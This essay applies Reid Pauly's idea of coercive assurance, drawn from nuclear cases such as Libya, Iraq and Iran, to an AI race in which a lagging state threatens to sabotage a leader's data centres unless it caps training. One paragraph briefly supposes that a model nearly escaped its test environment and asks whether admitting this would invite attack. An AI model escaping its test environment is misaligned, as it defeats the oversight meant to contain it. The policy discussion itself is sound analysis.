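A leading state that gives in to a rival's threat is also relying on the rival's promise not to carry it out. Suppose it caps its AI because the rival has threatened to sabotage its data centres. The rival still has its hackers and missiles, and has learned that threatening works. If the leading state expects the sabotage anyway, it has no reason to accept the cap.

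In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly uses the term "coercive assurance" for a pledge not to carry out a threat if the target complies. This differs from general reassurance, in which one state tells another that it means no harm. A state making a threat does mean harm, and has to convince its target that the harm depends on what the target does.

In 2017, hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock each one. The threat was credible because the hackers had already carried it out, but a week later only about 300 victims had paid. Many of the others doubted that paying would get their files back.

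Pauly argues that governments face an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe that the punishment will be withheld if the target complies. A stronger state can threaten more convincingly, but it can also attack more easily after the target complies. A president who gets a legislature to pass tough sanctions may be unable to lift them. Giving up the weapon would prove that the punishment won't come, but it would also end the threat.

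A target may have other reasons to expect punishment whatever it does. The threatening state may be using the same sanctions to enforce a second demand that the target hasn't met. An ally of the threatening state may attack on its own. Or the concession may reveal misconduct that nobody knew about and provoke a harsher response. Pauly proposes giving each demand its own punishment, controlling anyone who could spoil the deal, and showing the target how much the threatening state already knows.

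### South Africa and Iraq

Pauly tests this on nuclear weapons programmes. He counts 21 attempts to stop one with threats, of which 15 (71%) won some concession. That is about twice the usual success rate for coercion, but he counts even temporary concessions, such as a cancelled contract, as successes. He studies South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran closely because the United States put pressure on all four, their responses varied over time, and there is good evidence of what their leaders were thinking.

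In August 1977 the United States confronted South Africa with photographs of a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa called off the test and denied that it had ever planned one. President Carter was content to let South Africa save face by lying. The photographs made it easier for South Africa to concede, because doing so revealed nothing that Washington didn't already know.

South Africa then built six bombs in secret. Its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up nuclear weapons, so they saw nothing to gain from disarming. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues, but Congress passed broad anti-apartheid sanctions. South Africa dismantled its bombs after 1989 because its white leaders didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit them. Pauly doesn't credit assurance for the decision.

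Iraq destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but admitted to past work only when it thought its enemies already knew about it. Sanctions stayed in place, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors, although he expected the Americans to bomb Iraq in response, which they did. His behaviour also fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation that he feared inspectors would help overthrow him. In 2003 President Bush demanded that Saddam leave the country, but said privately that American troops would invade even if he left.

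Pauly admits one episode counts against his theory. Saddam let inspectors back in after a UN resolution in November 2002, when he had very little reason to think this would save him.

### Libya

From 1986 to 1998 the United States wanted to get rid of Muammar Qaddafi, so no concession that left him in power could have satisfied it. It later dropped that goal and then had to convince him of the change.

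The United States and Britain first offered to end UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

Talks about Libya's weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. Qaddafi suspected a trap. The Americans and British kept the talks secret from Israel, which might have bombed Libya, and from American hardliners such as John Bolton. In October the two governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libya's uranium enrichment programme. They showed Libya the evidence privately instead of announcing it, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts. In November they presented a recording of the head of Libya's nuclear programme talking to the smuggler A. Q. Khan.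 In early December the Libyans handed over designs for a nuclear warhead.

On December 13 American soldiers captured Saddam. Qaddafi hesitated and asked for assurances that he wouldn't be next. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, spent half an hour on the phone with him, and on December 19 Libya announced that it was giving up its programmes.

Libya's announcement came within days of the capture, and Bush's vice president, Dick Cheney, often cited this as proof that the Iraq war had frightened Qaddafi into giving in. The sequence supports Pauly better, since Libya had revealed its most secret work before the capture, and the capture nearly stopped the deal. Fear still mattered, and Pauly accepts that it made Qaddafi more willing to gamble. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, considers Libya's nuclear weapons project more a plan than a programme, in which case Qaddafi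 gave up less than it seemed. Pauly replies that Libya had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and thought a bomb was a few years away.

In 2011 the United States and Britain helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, although Britain had signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against Libya. Memoirs of the American debate suggest that the president's senior advisers didn't discuss the 2003 bargain. They were thinking about an imminent massacre. A few junior staff worried that Iran would conclude it needed nuclear weapons. The assurance may well have been sincere in 2003, but by 2011 the United States had a new president, who was responding to an emergency in Libya.

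### Iran, up to the 2026 war

Iran's behaviour is harder for Pauly's argument to explain. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iran suspended uranium enrichment and halted its organised effort to build a bomb, though Washington had offered it no assurance. So a frightening enough threat can win concessions without assurance. But Iran also continued part of its research in secret. A leading state that halted its AI project out of fear might also continue part of it in secret.

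The 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted strict limits and inspections, fits the theory better. Negotiators separated the sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme from those over missiles, terrorism and human rights. President Obama agreed a law with Congress that let the deal stand unless Congress rejected it. He also discouraged Israel from attacking alone, partly by withholding the tanker aircraft and heavy bombs it wanted.

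Others credit the election of a more moderate Iranian president in 2013, or the American offer to let Iran keep some enrichment. Pauly answers that secret talks had begun in 2012, under the previous president, and that the great powers had signalled as early as 2006 that they could accept some enrichment. He also notes that Iran began serious talks only after the danger of an Israeli attack had passed. This suggests that the assurances helped, but sanctions were hurting Iran most in the same years, so the timing can't show how much.

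Later events are better evidence. In 2018 President Trump left the deal, restored the sanctions and made twelve demands covering far more than nuclear weapons. Iran had negotiated before when its oil exports were about a million barrels a day. Exports fell to that level again, and by 2020 to less than half of it, but this time Iran enriched more uranium. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon it. A senior American official called this "a reasonable-sounding demand that no real democracy can make".

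Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* recounts that the United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, in the middle of negotiations. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, while talks were still under way. Reader Supported News' *For Iran, Trump's Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not* reports that the officials Iran would have needed to complete an agreement died in the first hours, and it explains the failure with Pauly's dilemma. The United States and Iran signed a fourteen-point memorandum on 17 June to end the war, but Small Wars Journal's *Destruction is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump declared the ceasefire "over" in early July and that both sides were attacking again by mid-July.

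Some accounts emphasise problems other than assurance. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran tried to use its closeness to a bomb as leverage and made itself less secure. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* finds that American policy repeatedly lacked other things that threats need, such as knowledge of the adversary and realistic expectations. McCallion (2026) argues in *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy* that the war is a reason to rely on threats much less. These explanations are compatible with Pauly's. Being close to a bomb gave Iran's enemies a reason to attack, and their attacks during negotiations gave Iran a reason to distrust any deal. A half-built superintelligence could put its owner in a similar position, because it would alarm others before it could protect its owner.

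### Which rival would stop

The state making the threat would be behind in AI, whereas in Pauly's cases the United States made the threats and was far stronger than its targets. This should make a promise to stop the threats easier to believe, because Pauly expects promises to be more credible between equals, who can each punish the other for cheating. If China attacked after the United States accepted a cap, the United States could retaliate and switch its chips back on.

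Covert sabotage makes the promise harder to check. Everyone can see whether a government has lifted sanctions or launched missiles. But if a training run fails after the deal, the developers may not know whether Chinese hackers sabotaged it or their own engineers made a mistake. China could help by revealing and removing any malicious software it had planted, though that would also expose its methods.

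A rival that fears loss of control can state a condition for ending its threat. It might demand that no training run go above a certain size until inspectors from both countries have finished a list of tests. Once the leading state complies, an attack would gain the rival very little and might drive the project into hiding, where nobody could inspect it. The condition has to be something the leading state can do. A demand for proof that the system is safe would never end the threat, because nobody knows how to prove that.

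Even a rival that fears loss of control might attack because of what it learns. If the leading state admits that a model nearly escaped from its test environment, the rival gets the information it wanted, but the admission might also convince it to strike. Qaddafi, too, worried that confessing would invite an attack. The rival could promise in advance that a prompt report would lead to a joint halt, and could share what it already knew about earlier incidents. But sharing intelligence can expose its sources. The CIA risked exposing its informants in Khan's network by seizing the ship bound for Libya.

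A rival that fears dominance has no obvious point at which to stop making threats. If the leading state limits its training runs, it still has more chips. If it also limits its chips, it may still have better algorithms, engineers and allies. The rival could make each new threat in good faith, since any of these could give the leading state a dangerous advantage.

Each concession can also make the next one harder to refuse. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications when it gave up the Sudetenland in 1938. A state that closes some of its data centres has less spare capacity if a rival attacks the rest, and it may lose the lead that let it threaten retaliation.

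### One cap and two further demands

Suppose Beijing threatens to sabotage American data centres unless Washington stops adding AI chips. Washington agrees. A year later Beijing points out that the United States still has five times as many chips as China, and demands a cut. Then it demands the training methods that let American companies do more with each chip. The table gives made-up figures for Washington's losses at each step.

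| Beijing's demand | Cost of accepting | Cost of sabotage if Washington refuses | Total given up so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop adding chips | 15 | 40 | 15 |
| Cut the number of chips by 40% | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Hand over training methods | 25 | 60 | 60 |

At each demand, Washington loses less by accepting than by refusing. But accepting all three means losing 60 in total, while refusing the first would have meant losing only 40. If Washington foresees all three demands, it should refuse the first.

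If q is the chance that the two later demands will follow, Washington loses an average of 15 + 45q by accepting the first. That is less than 40 only if q is below about 56%. For a rival that fears loss of control, q might be 20%, which makes the average loss 24, so Washington accepts. For a rival that fears dominance, q might be 80% and the average loss 51, so Washington refuses. This leaves Beijing worse off too, because even if the first concession would have satisfied it, Washington won't make that concession without believing Beijing would stop there.

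Something like this happened before the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the United States had cut off most of Japan's oil, Japan offered significant concessions in late August 1941. President Roosevelt responded by adding two more conditions, and in November he made ten further demands. Japanese leaders decided that the embargo would never end and went to war. Pauly takes this history from the political scientist Dale Copeland, and he grants that coercion alone can't explain why such a militaristic government fought.

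### How the rival could make its promise believable

The rival could state all its demands at the start, with a separate penalty for each. For example, breaking a limit on training runs might lead to a halt in chip sales, while disputes over Taiwan would have no effect on the AI deal. The list should include changes that both sides can foresee. A cap on computing power has to fall as algorithms improve, so a treaty could schedule the cuts in advance to keep them from looking like new demands.

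China also can't promise that Russia or any other potential attacker will leave American data centres alone. Delaney thinks Russia may have a stronger reason than China to sabotage them, so the United States might want Russia to sign any agreement too before it gave up anything large.

Small steps reduce the risk of being cheated. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* (2025), Pauly recommends bargains built from small mutual concessions and warns against concessions that shift the balance of power. In a similar bargain over AI, the leading state might switch off 5% of its largest training clusters while the rival removed its malicious software from one company's networks. Each would check that the other had done its part before taking the next step. If the rival attacked or added a demand, the leading state could switch the chips back on.

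A concession that the leading state can quickly reverse doesn't protect the rival for long. If the leading state can restart its idle chips in a day, it could exceed the cap a day after deciding to. But if it has destroyed them, it can't restart them in response to a new demand. A compromise would be to store some essential parts under joint guard, so that restarting the chips took perhaps two months. That might give the rival time to react without leaving the leading state helpless.

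Limits that also bind the rival would give it a reason to stop asking for more concessions. An equal ceiling wouldn't do this if the rival were far below it, because the rival could demand a lower ceiling without giving anything up. A rule that both sides must cut by the same percentage would work better. If China wanted the United States to give up 40% of its chips, it would have to give up 40% of its own. A rival that really feared dominance might object that equal percentage cuts preserve the American lead, so the rule would suit changes made after the two sides had agreed on a starting ratio.

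### Pledges not to attack, backed by resilience

In February 2026, Mazarr proposed a plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He doesn't expect the pledges to be enough, so the plan also includes better intelligence about AI progress, continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall far behind, and above all resilience. The United States would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure, improve its cyber defences, and prepare society to keep working through an attack.

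He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, and he objects that MAIM relies instead on the threat of a first strike. Under his plan, the leading state wouldn't have to trust the rival's pledge completely, because the rival would achieve less by breaking it.

Resilience could alarm a rival, though. Dispersing and hiding a project makes it harder to attack but also harder to inspect. A rival that fears dominance would see the leading state continuing to invest in AI behind better defences, while one that fears loss of control would worry that nobody outside could stop a dangerous system. Mazarr is less troubled by this because he expects progress to be slow and uneven. If he is wrong, the leading state could still declare where its data centres are and harden them against sabotage, while letting inspectors in to count the chips.

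### Giving up the leverage

One objection to any pledge not to attack is that it removes the threat that produced the deal. If China stopped threatening American data centres, the United States might decide that it no longer needed the cap. Giving up leverage for a promise is risky, as Ukraine found when it gave up its warheads in return for the Budapest Memorandum and was later invaded by Russia, one of the signatories.

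China could keep the ability to attack but would have to promise not to use it while the United States kept to the cap. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. The United States could still have invaded, and the Soviet Union could have tried to send missiles again. According to historians whom Pauly cites, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to accept that promise even without the secret American offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey. The Iran deal also left the American threat in place. Its limits were meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which Washington thought was long enough to detect a secret effort and destroy it.

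An AI cap would need to provide similar warning. If the leading state could break the cap and finish a decisive system in twelve days, the rival would want to keep its malicious software in place and its missiles ready, and its promise to end the threats would reassure nobody. With several months' warning, the rival could risk removing the software and rebuild the threat only if the leading state cheated.

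Pauly also finds that a state can give a believable assurance more easily when it demands that another state not do something new than when it demands that the other state give up something it has. On the Korean Peninsula, he argues, pressing North Korea to surrender its nuclear weapons undermines the assurance that it will be safe if it doesn't use them. A rival that wants to limit superintelligence would therefore do better to name the limit before anyone has crossed it. The leading state could then comply by not starting a training run, and it would still have its existing systems and chips if the rival made another demand.
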